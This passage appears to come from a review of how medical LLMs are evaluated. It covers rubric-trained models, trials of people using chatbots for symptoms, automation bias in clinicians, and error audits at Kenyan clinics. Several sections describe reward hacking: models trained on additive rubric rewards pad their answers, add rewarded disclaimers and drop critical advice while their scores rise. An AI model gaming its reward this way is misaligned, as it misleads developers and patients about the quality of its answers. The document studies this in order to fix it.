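| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

This is probably because it's much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. In RubricHub, 90.2 percent of the weight rewards including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6 percent rewards avoiding errors and other faults. Training raised the model's score on the first kind of criteria from 27.6 to 42.5 percent of the available points, but lowered its score on the second from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

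Safety disclaimers show the problem most clearly. The model met 60.4 percent of the criteria that require one, up from 25.6 percent, the largest gain of any category. It had learned to add the warnings that the rubric rewards, but judges who rated safety without the rubric scored its answers slightly lower than before.

The fall in factual correctness seems to come mostly from the model making more statements. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The rating depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a long answer scores worse than a short one with the same error rate. Rating answers this way is defensible because a patient who reads the long answer sees more false statements,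 but a lower score doesn't mean that the model has less medical knowledge.

On HealthBench the conflict was much weaker. Among 718 questions without ties, judges using the physicians' criteria preferred the trained model on 68 percent, rubric-free judges preferred the untrained one on 57 percent, and the verdicts were opposite on 42 percent. One reason may be that the physicians put 22.5 percent of the weight on things being absent from an answer. The rubric-free ratings also fell less, which the weighting can't explain because those judges never saw the criteria, but the answers had also grown less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. For this model, a rise of about 0.1 in the HealthBench score came with answers that the rubric-free judges liked slightly less overall and considered about equally safe.

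### How small points pay for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a sharper conflict, this time between two sets of physician-written criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions for 300 steps, with Doubao-mini as the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the model's HealthBench answers twice, once on the example-specific criteria and once on the consensus criteria. Averaged over three training runs, the example-specific score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 points out of 100, while the consensus score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a version with twice as many parameters, the consensus score fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

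The example-specific criteria dominate the usual HealthBench total, so a developer who reported only that total would have announced an improvement. When the team repeated the smaller model's training and tested it at intervals, the consensus score dropped early, from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

The researchers blame the reward's compensatory scoring, which adds up points across criteria. Zheng and colleagues also object to this kind of scoring. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, so a model in training can gain the most from the easy ones. To measure this before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

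| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did. An answer that dropped this advice but mentioned one more medical term would score about 6 points higher. The rubrics have around 30 criteria per question, so each contributes little to the total, and none penalized the needless test.

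One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply. The first requires the answer to recommend care with suitable urgency and not bury the referral in text, and the second requires it to ask for missing details or explain what to do in the likely scenarios. The trained model's 10,890-character answer met neither criterion, according to DeepSeek.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

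reward = Σ Wₖ·Πqᵢ ÷ Σ Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. The product Πqᵢ runs over the criteria in the group, so a single failure makes it 0. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. In practice, an LLM rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the grader gives the answer one verdict per group.

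The conjunctive rule gives a model little reward for learning one criterion in a group unless it already usually meets the others. Suppose a rubric worth 30 points has three emergency criteria worth 5 points each. Under addition, meeting any one of them adds 5 ÷ 30 = 0.17 to the reward. Under the conjunctive rule, meeting all three adds 0.50, and meeting only one or two adds nothing. If the model meets each of the other two criteria independently 20 percent of the time, learning to meet the third adds only 0.50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 on average. If it meets each of them 90 percent of the time, learning to meet the third adds 0.41.

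The team trained the model with several versions of the reward, three times each:

| Training reward | Consensus criteria | Example-specific criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, answers 42 percent shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Points added up, plus one criterion about staying on topic | 34.2 | 33.7 |
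| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the grader | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus the criterion about staying on topic | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing a word recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up points is part of the problem. But a single overall score from the grader worked equally well, so the results don't show that the all-or-nothing rule is the best fix, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

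*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the damage to what rubrics leave out, and the results in the table support that explanation about as well. Adding one criterion, which requires the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points without any grouping. Some of that gain comes from training the model on roughly what the score measures, since the new criterion resembles what the consensus criteria check. Both explanations are probably right, but the two remedies together still left the model 11 points below where it started.

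ProRubric still adds points across groups. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorts 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), the expected tests (36) and clear language (20). An answer that fails to send this patient for urgent care can still earn 174 of 233 points, a score of 0.75. To prevent this, a developer would need a criterion that can cancel the whole score.

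The model scored highest on the consensus criteria when the researchers trained it without reinforcement learning, by having it imitate example answers that were each the best of six by rubric score. Its consensus score rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench score on the example-specific criteria rose from 26.1 to 35.1 (on a slightly different set of questions from the table). Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5. Some of the gain may come from whichever model wrote the examples. Still, using a rubric to pick good answers seems much safer than training a model to keep raising its score.

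### Coverage at the expense of precision

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the same problem using two terms from information retrieval, recall and precision. An answer's recall is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and its precision is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. To decide which sentences are necessary, each criterion the answer meets is worth one credit, split equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If four sentences help to meet a criterion by telling the reader to see a doctor, each gets a quarter of a credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across all criteria reaches a threshold, which an LLM sets for each answer.

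The standard reward measures recall alone. Another sentence can raise recall or leave it unchanged, so unless it triggers one of the few penalties, the model loses nothing by writing it. Ryu and colleagues propose a reward called FORK that combines both measures:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β gives recall more weight. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, six of them necessary and correct, and meets half of the criteria by weight. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.50 and its reward is 0.55. The model then adds ten more sentences, of which only one is necessary and correct, and recall rises to 0.60. Precision falls to 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35, and the reward falls to 0.44. The standard reward would have risen from 0.50 to 0.60.

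The team trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same medical questions as in the first experiment, and GPT-5.4 judged the results. All figures except length are percentages, and "preferred" means the rubric-free judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length (characters) | Preferred | HealthBench recall | HealthBench preferred |
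| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | 13.4 | – |
| Recall only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 | 25.9 | 7.1 |
| Recall, with two extra criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 | 26.1 | 18.5 |
| An LLM's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 71.6 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 | 25.2 | 74.1 |

The HealthBench columns bear most directly on whether a physician-written rubric can predict usefulness. The recall-only model and the FORK model covered the physicians' criteria almost equally well, at 25.9 and 25.2 percent, so coverage alone does not distinguish them. But GPT-5.4 preferred the recall-only model to the untrained model in only 7.1 percent of comparisons, and preferred the FORK model to the untrained model in 74.1 percent.

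The two extra criteria in the third row required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They barely helped on the RubricHub questions, although a single extra criterion had helped considerably in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The weights probably explain the difference. A criterion with an ordinary weight is easily outweighed by 30 others, but the one added in that experiment weighed as much as an average group of the original criteria, or between a fifth and a half of their total weight.

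Some of the damage was obvious repetition. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the recall-only model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and then started again several times, listing the same allergy drugs until it ran out of space. Answers averaged 9,195 characters, which suggests that many reached the limit of 2,000 tokens (word fragments). The 3.1 percent figure probably overstates the harm that rubric training does to a carefully tested product, because a commercial developer would notice this repetition within minutes, although milder padding would be harder to spot.

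The FORK model's advantage over the untrained model came from completeness and safety, not factual correctness. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 for the untrained model, 4.81 for the FORK model and 3.77 for the recall-only model.

### Training that seems to have worked

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) involved physicians much more closely. They collected 7,034 medical questions from real users, each with two model answers, and had three physicians choose the better one. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria from the majority's choice. One physician then suggested revisions and another checked them, until both approved. The work took 632 hours, or just over five minutes per question.

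After training on these criteria, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 5.2 to 22.9 on the hard subset of HealthBench and from 40.6 to 51.0 on the full set. It also improved on LLMEval-Med, which draws partly on health records, from 66.1 to 81.7 for safety and ethics and from 39.2 to 46.1 for reasoning. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a general test in which an LLM compares whole answers, it rose from 15.0 to 39.7. A model that had only learned to pad its answers for one checklist would probably not improve on all of these tests, although LLM judges often favor longer answers.

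The physicians' revisions made a modest difference. Training on GPT-5.1's unrevised draft criteria gave 21.2 on the hard subset, 46.9 on the full set, and 85.3 on safety and ethics. The safety and ethics score was higher than with the revised criteria.

The results may differ from those of the three earlier experiments because the questions came from real users and the criteria started from physicians' choices between answers. Much shorter training may also explain the difference. Lyu and colleagues stopped when performance leveled off, typically within 20 steps. Alternatively, some damage may have gone undetected, because a HealthBench total score can rise while the consensus score falls.

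*Health-SCORE* offers a second favorable case. A team at Optum, a US health services company, condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks with health data into 29 general ones, and an LLM selected the relevant ones for each question. On new questions, models trained on the selected criteria scored about as well on physicians' question-specific criteria as models trained on such criteria. They also outscored models trained with any of the alternative rewards when tested on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark whose safety and effectiveness criteria were written by other experts. This suggests that the models learned more than the habits of one group of physicians.

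An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 on the health data tasks with only the relevant criteria applied to each question, compared with 0.051 with all 29 applied to every question. The evidence is limited to rubric scores from GPT-4.1, with one training run per setup. The team warns that a model trained on rubrics may neglect clinically relevant factors that no criterion measures.

### Who decides that an answer is worse?

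The main objection to the three unfavorable experiments is that LLMs made the judgments. If LLM graders are unreliable enough to be exploited during training, their judgments that the trained model got worse may be unreliable too.

This objection has some force because of the instructions given to the judges. In the first experiment, the rubric-free judges were told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. A judge with these instructions will naturally mark down a model that has learned to write long lists. Ryu and colleagues used the same prompt for their main results, then tried a different one on some of their models. With the new prompt, one FORK variant's win rate against the untrained model rose from 20.7 to 88.6 percent, and another's rose from 14.3 to 65.2 percent. They did not retest the recall-only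 model, so its 3.1 percent result may depend heavily on the prompt.

The size of the measured effect also depends on the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the smaller model's score on the consensus criteria fell 28.1 points after training when DeepSeek graded it, but 8.2 points when the grader was Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader. Its score on example-specific criteria rose 5.5 points under DeepSeek and 17.7 under Doubao-lite. In rubric-free comparisons that produced a clear winner, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model 66 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 94 percent of the time. In comparisons against the ProRubric model, these two judges disagreed about which model was better.

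But all of these judges rated the medical answers worse after ordinary rubric training. In the first experiment, each of the three panel members preferred the untrained model on 68 to 73 percent of questions. The drop in scores on the consensus criteria also doesn't depend on an LLM's general preferences, because physicians had specified what a good answer should do. It is therefore fairly well supported that this training made the answers worse, but how much worse is very uncertain.

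Physicians have checked some of these judges, but mostly on whether an answer meets a given criterion. In the first experiment, the panel members matched medical experts' verdicts with a macro F1 of about 0.80, on answers from older GPT-4 models. DeepSeek scored 0.62 on HealthBench's physician verdicts, where physicians average 0.65 against one another. It did worst on criteria about the complexity of responses (0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians), which is a concern when the answers run to 11,700 characters. None of these checks tested whether the judges can tell which of two whole answers is better. The closest evidence is from Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, whose LLM judge agreed moderately with clinicians, when they were unanimous, on which answer was better, but much less on which was safer. A finding that training made answers worse overall is therefore easier to believe than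 one about safety, where the judges saw little change anyway.

A blinded comparison, in which physicians judge answers from before and after training without knowing which is which, would be stronger evidence. Lyu and colleagues had physicians compare other models' answers to create training data, and the results give some idea of how consistent such judgments would be. All three physicians agreed on 55.2 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent if they had chosen at random, and kappa was 0.47. The physicians' choices matched those of the original users only 60 to 64 percent of the time, so patients might well judge the answers differently from doctors.

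Such a comparison would cost about $1,800 with 300 questions, three physicians per question and five minutes per judgment. That is 75 hours of work at the $24 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid. It would measure the physicians' majority preference to within about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether they share the rubric-free judges' 78 percent preference for the untrained model.

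## Controlled studies of people using the models

Answers that physicians prefer in a blinded comparison help patients only if patients can get such answers from the model and act on them. Researchers can test this safely by giving people a written case, letting some of them use a model, and comparing their decisions. In a large British study, members of the public decided no better with a model than without one, although the models did well on the same cases when tested alone. Results for doctors and medical students are more mixed, and wrong advice can make doctors' decisions considerably worse.

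### Ten scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had three doctors write ten everyday scenarios and revise them until all three agreed on the best course of action. The five options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and the team combined their lists into an answer key. The underlying illnesses ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain.

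The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care for each and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 answers. An answer was correct on conditions if at least one condition it named appeared in the key.

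The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the results in percent, and how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the case.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to a participant | Right level of care, model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
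| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |
| Average | 94.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95 percent interval 1.45 to 2.13). If model users named one in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47 percent. For serious "red flag" conditions, the control group's odds were 1.57 times those of model users.

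The groups did not differ detectably on the level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate the urgency of the case. With 600 answers per group, the study could have missed a true difference of about 5 percentage points. But GPT-4o alone beat Llama 3 alone by 16 points on this question, while people using either model scored within about 2 points of the control group, judging from the test statistics. Choosing the model with the higher solo score would therefore have made almost no difference to these users' answers on the level of care.

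The gap between the models alone and the people using them is probably somewhat exaggerated. The question asked for all relevant conditions and the scoring didn't penalize wrong answers, so a model that lists many conditions has an advantage over people, who listed 1.33 on average. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, and it is the comparison that matters for deciding whether to offer people a chatbot.

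### Where the conversations failed

Participants often left out important information when they described their symptoms to the models. The models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when they were given the full scenario, but in only 69 percent of conversations with participants. To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later.

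The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One participant received part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

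The larger loss came between the conversation and the final answer. A relevant condition came up in 69 percent of conversations but in only about half as many final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly more than if participants had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

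This is a difficult choice for someone without medical training, and the way people asked sometimes made it harder. Several participants mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's replies could be. Two seem to have trusted the model because it came across as human, and one of them explained that it "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them later. Some participants noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it, so the model's errors did not always lead to bad decisions.

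### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Bean and colleagues checked whether two simpler tests would have revealed the problem. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60 percent. Their accuracy on questions about a scenario's conditions was largely unrelated to how well people did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent while its users' success rate was below 20 percent.

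The participants had to decide which facts to tell the model and then which of its suggestions to believe. Exams don't test these skills because each question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, one of which is right.

In the second test, the team replaced the participants with GPT-4o and instructed it to play a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3 percent, much better than the real participants. They also behaved too uniformly. The team ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never.

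The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For the level of care, the regression slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so when simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than another, real users did only 6 to 10 points better on average. For conditions, the slopes were around zero or slightly negative. These estimates are all imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

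The study did not include a physician-written rubric, so it doesn't show directly that HealthBench would have failed in the same way. HealthBench might do better than an exam, because some of its criteria give points for asking for missing details or writing in plain language. But it grades one reply to a fixed conversation, so its scores can't reflect cases where a real person would leave out the decisive symptom or remember the wrong part of a good reply. Its scores would probably predict users' decisions better than exam results do, but still not well.

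### Newer models and people's own symptoms

The participants were paid volunteers imagining an illness, without the fear or pain that might make a real patient more careful or more confused. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the three models are now more than two years old. Better medical knowledge alone would probably not change the result much, because the models already named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. A newer model could help more by asking for missing symptoms and stating clearly which possibility matters most. It could also recommend the right level of care more often, since the 2024 models did so only a little more than half the time.

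The closest later trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people. Participants read one of 48 cases, guessed the cause and the urgency, then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The trial excludes people who finish in under 360 seconds with DeepSeek or under 180 seconds with a search engine. The higher cutoff for DeepSeek could remove more of the hasty participants from that group and make DeepSeek look better than it is.

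Tests of newer models without users have found opposite faults in their advice on urgency. In a study described in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, only a few models, including o3 and GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment. Another research group found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) challenges this result, arguing that whoever writes such a test case has already done much of the triage and that the format itself changes the measured failure rate. However, it did not use the original scenarios, and at least one of its own described a much more obvious emergency.

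To address the problem of missing information, Google researchers adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask about a person's circumstances before settling on an answer (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Better Health Conversations*). In a blinded study, 130 people tried the adapted and ordinary versions on their own health questions, in random order. They rated the adapted version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. It also showed the current best answer in a separate column, which may explain part of the preference. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions.

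*SymptomAI* (2026) comes closer to checking the answers. Fitbit users in the United States described their own symptoms to an AI agent, and the researchers randomly assigned them to versions of the agent with different instructions. Of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation, 1,228 could be linked to a diagnosis they later reported. Those 9 percent may differ from the rest, for example because people who see a doctor tend to be sicker. Every group used an AI agent, so the study can show which instructions work better but not whether the agent works better than a search engine.

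None of these studies reports a physician-rubric score for its models next to the decisions of the people who used them.

### Doctors and students with a model

The early trials with doctors come closer to that comparison, because researchers graded the doctors' own answers with rubrics. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians had an hour for up to six cases, and the rubric covered the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps.

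The physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports an adjusted difference of 2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Even the top of the interval is only half that lead, so the physicians who used GPT-4 did not gain most of the model's advantage on the same rubric. The trial did not establish why, and the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory.

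The second trial had a better result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 physicians on five cases about managing a patient's care. Physicians using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on the rubric (2.7 to 10.2), but they also spent about 119 seconds longer on each case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time. Some may also come from physicians copying items from GPT-4's list, which would meet more of the rubric's criteria, just as a model in training meets more by writing longer answers.

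A later trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, avoids the second problem by counting correct diagnoses. In it, 68 students worked on written cases, and those with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. The students had far more to gain than experienced doctors would, because experienced doctors would recognize some of these diseases unaided. The trial is good evidence that a model can help when the user lacks specific knowledge and the case description already contains the important facts.

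The users in the British study also lacked medical knowledge, but they had to decide what to tell the model, and most of the illnesses were common ones for which search engines work well. These factors could explain why the results differ, although no trial has varied them one at a time. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence on whether LLM access makes clinicians more accurate "limited and mixed".

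### When the advice is wrong

An average benefit can hide harm in the cases where the model errs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of this harm, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used simulated advice rather than an LLM. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

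| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how reliable advice must be before it helps. Suppose the moderately experienced radiologists would have rated 75 percent of mammograms correctly without any suggestion. For them to do as well with suggestions, about 89 percent of the suggestions would have to be right (0.89 × 81.3 + 0.11 × 24.8 = 75). In the experiment, the suggestions were right in 70 percent of the last 40 cases, which would give the radiologists an accuracy of only 64 percent. Real products may err less often, and doctors may become more suspicious after repeated mistakes, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be but not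 how often it occurs.

Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses much less accurate than they were without advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10 percent cannot rise tenfold. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast imaging cases, residents with more training were much less prone to this bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the analysis covered only 20 residents.

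Showing physicians a model's reasoning may not help them when its answer is biased. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw an LLM's answer and then its reasoning. When the LLM's answer was biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The odds ratios are extremely imprecise, with one interval running from 6 to 5,868. They also count unchanged and worse answers together, although a physician whose answer stayed the same may have ignored bad advice.

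Doctors may be more prone to over-reliance when suggestions arrive before they have formed their own view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and also found signs of over-reliance. A rubric deducts the same points for an error any doctor would notice as for one most would follow, so two models with equal scores could do very different amounts of harm.

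### One product with a high score and satisfied users

DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by the German company Synduct, has both a rubric score and a user study. Ravichandran and colleagues report that it scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 most difficult conversations in HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. On 100 of these conversations, DR. INFO scored 0.72, while two rival assistants for clinicians scored lower, OpenEvidence at 0.49 and Pathway at 0.48.

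DR. INFO's lead over GPT-5 is hard to interpret because Synduct took the GPT-5 score from OpenAI's published results. In the Swiss comparison of graders, a single model's scores on this subset varied between graders by more than that lead. Unlike the general models, DR. INFO also searches medical literature before it answers. The comparison with the two rival assistants is fairer because Synduct scored all three systems on the same conversations, but no outside group ran it.

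In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal to use the assistant on five working days in October 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 4.27 that it saved them time and 4.16 that it improved their clinical decisions. Sixteen of them also said how likely they were to recommend it, which gave a net promoter score (the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics) of 81.2. The score would be 44.8 if the 13 who did not answer were all neither enthusiasts nor critics, and zero if they were all critics.

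These ratings are weak evidence that the assistant improved care. Nobody checked whether its answers were correct, and a physician may rate a plausible wrong answer as highly as a right one. There was no comparison group, so novelty may explain some of the ratings. Participation in the daily form also fell, from 27 people on the first day to 12 on the fifth. Students rated the assistant's help with decisions at 4.75, while attending physicians rated it at 3.94. Students may benefit more, or they may be less able to spot mistakes.

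Participants' impressions that they saved time also need to be checked against measured times, because physicians in the management trial took about two minutes longer per case with GPT-4. The participants' complaints may be more informative than their ratings. Of the 16 who answered the final questions, eight found DR. INFO slow and six found its answers too general or superficial, although it had scored far higher than competing systems on completeness.

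The two studies don't even show that a higher rubric score goes with greater satisfaction. OpenEvidence scored much lower than DR. INFO on HealthBench, but physicians in a separate evaluation cited by Corga da Silva and colleagues gave it 3.60 out of 4, a rating at least as favorable as DR. INFO's. The questions, scales and users differed, so this does not show that physicians prefer OpenEvidence. DR. INFO's HealthBench scores date from February 2026, four months after the pilot, and may belong to a later version than the one the physicians used.

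Synduct employed all the researchers who ran the pilot, and five of them co-founded the company. It also funded the benchmark study, which has mostly the same authors. They acknowledge the main weakness and call for independent experts to check the assistant's answers to real clinical questions.

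## Error audits in working clinics

Physicians have audited visit records for errors with AI Consult, the tool at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, but not with DR. INFO. Clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in all four categories that the physicians rated. The evidence that their patients did better is much weaker. A similar audit in Nigeria suggests that physicians who only read the notes may see an improvement that physicians who examined the patients don't.

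### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how AI Consult checks their work. Whenever a clinician finishes a key field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines, details about Penda and sample responses. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

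In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhea but no parasites in the stool. AI Consult gave a red alert, and the clinician removed the drug and kept the rehydration salts. In another visit, AI Consult gave a yellow alert because the clinician hadn't recorded how often a 10-month-old was passing loose stools. The clinician added the frequency, which may have changed only the record and not the child's treatment.

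Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, which HealthBench doesn't measure. Advice is awkward to act on if it arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient, so Penda reworked the software until replies took less than three seconds on average.

*Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the study, also mentions that HealthBench performance doubled from GPT-4o to the later model o3. AI Consult used only GPT-4o, so the study can show what one tool adds to ordinary care, but not whether a model with a higher rubric score would add more.

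### Fewer errors in the records

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the start, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. OpenAI had selected them through a process described in its HealthBench paper. The physicians knew that the visits took place in Kenyan primary care, but not that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored the history, investigations (tests), diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover the period from March 1, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

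| Category | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | about 28% | about 19% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | about 35% | about 31% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | about 35% | about 29% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | about 57% | about 50% | 13.9 |

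The error rates can be calculated from the other two columns. For treatment, avoiding one error per 13.9 visits is a drop of 7.2 percentage points, which is a 12.7 percent reduction from an error rate of 57 percent. After adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the reductions for diagnosis and treatment barely changed (16.8 and 12.2 percent). The reduction for history fell to 25.3 percent, and the reduction for investigations was no longer statistically significant.

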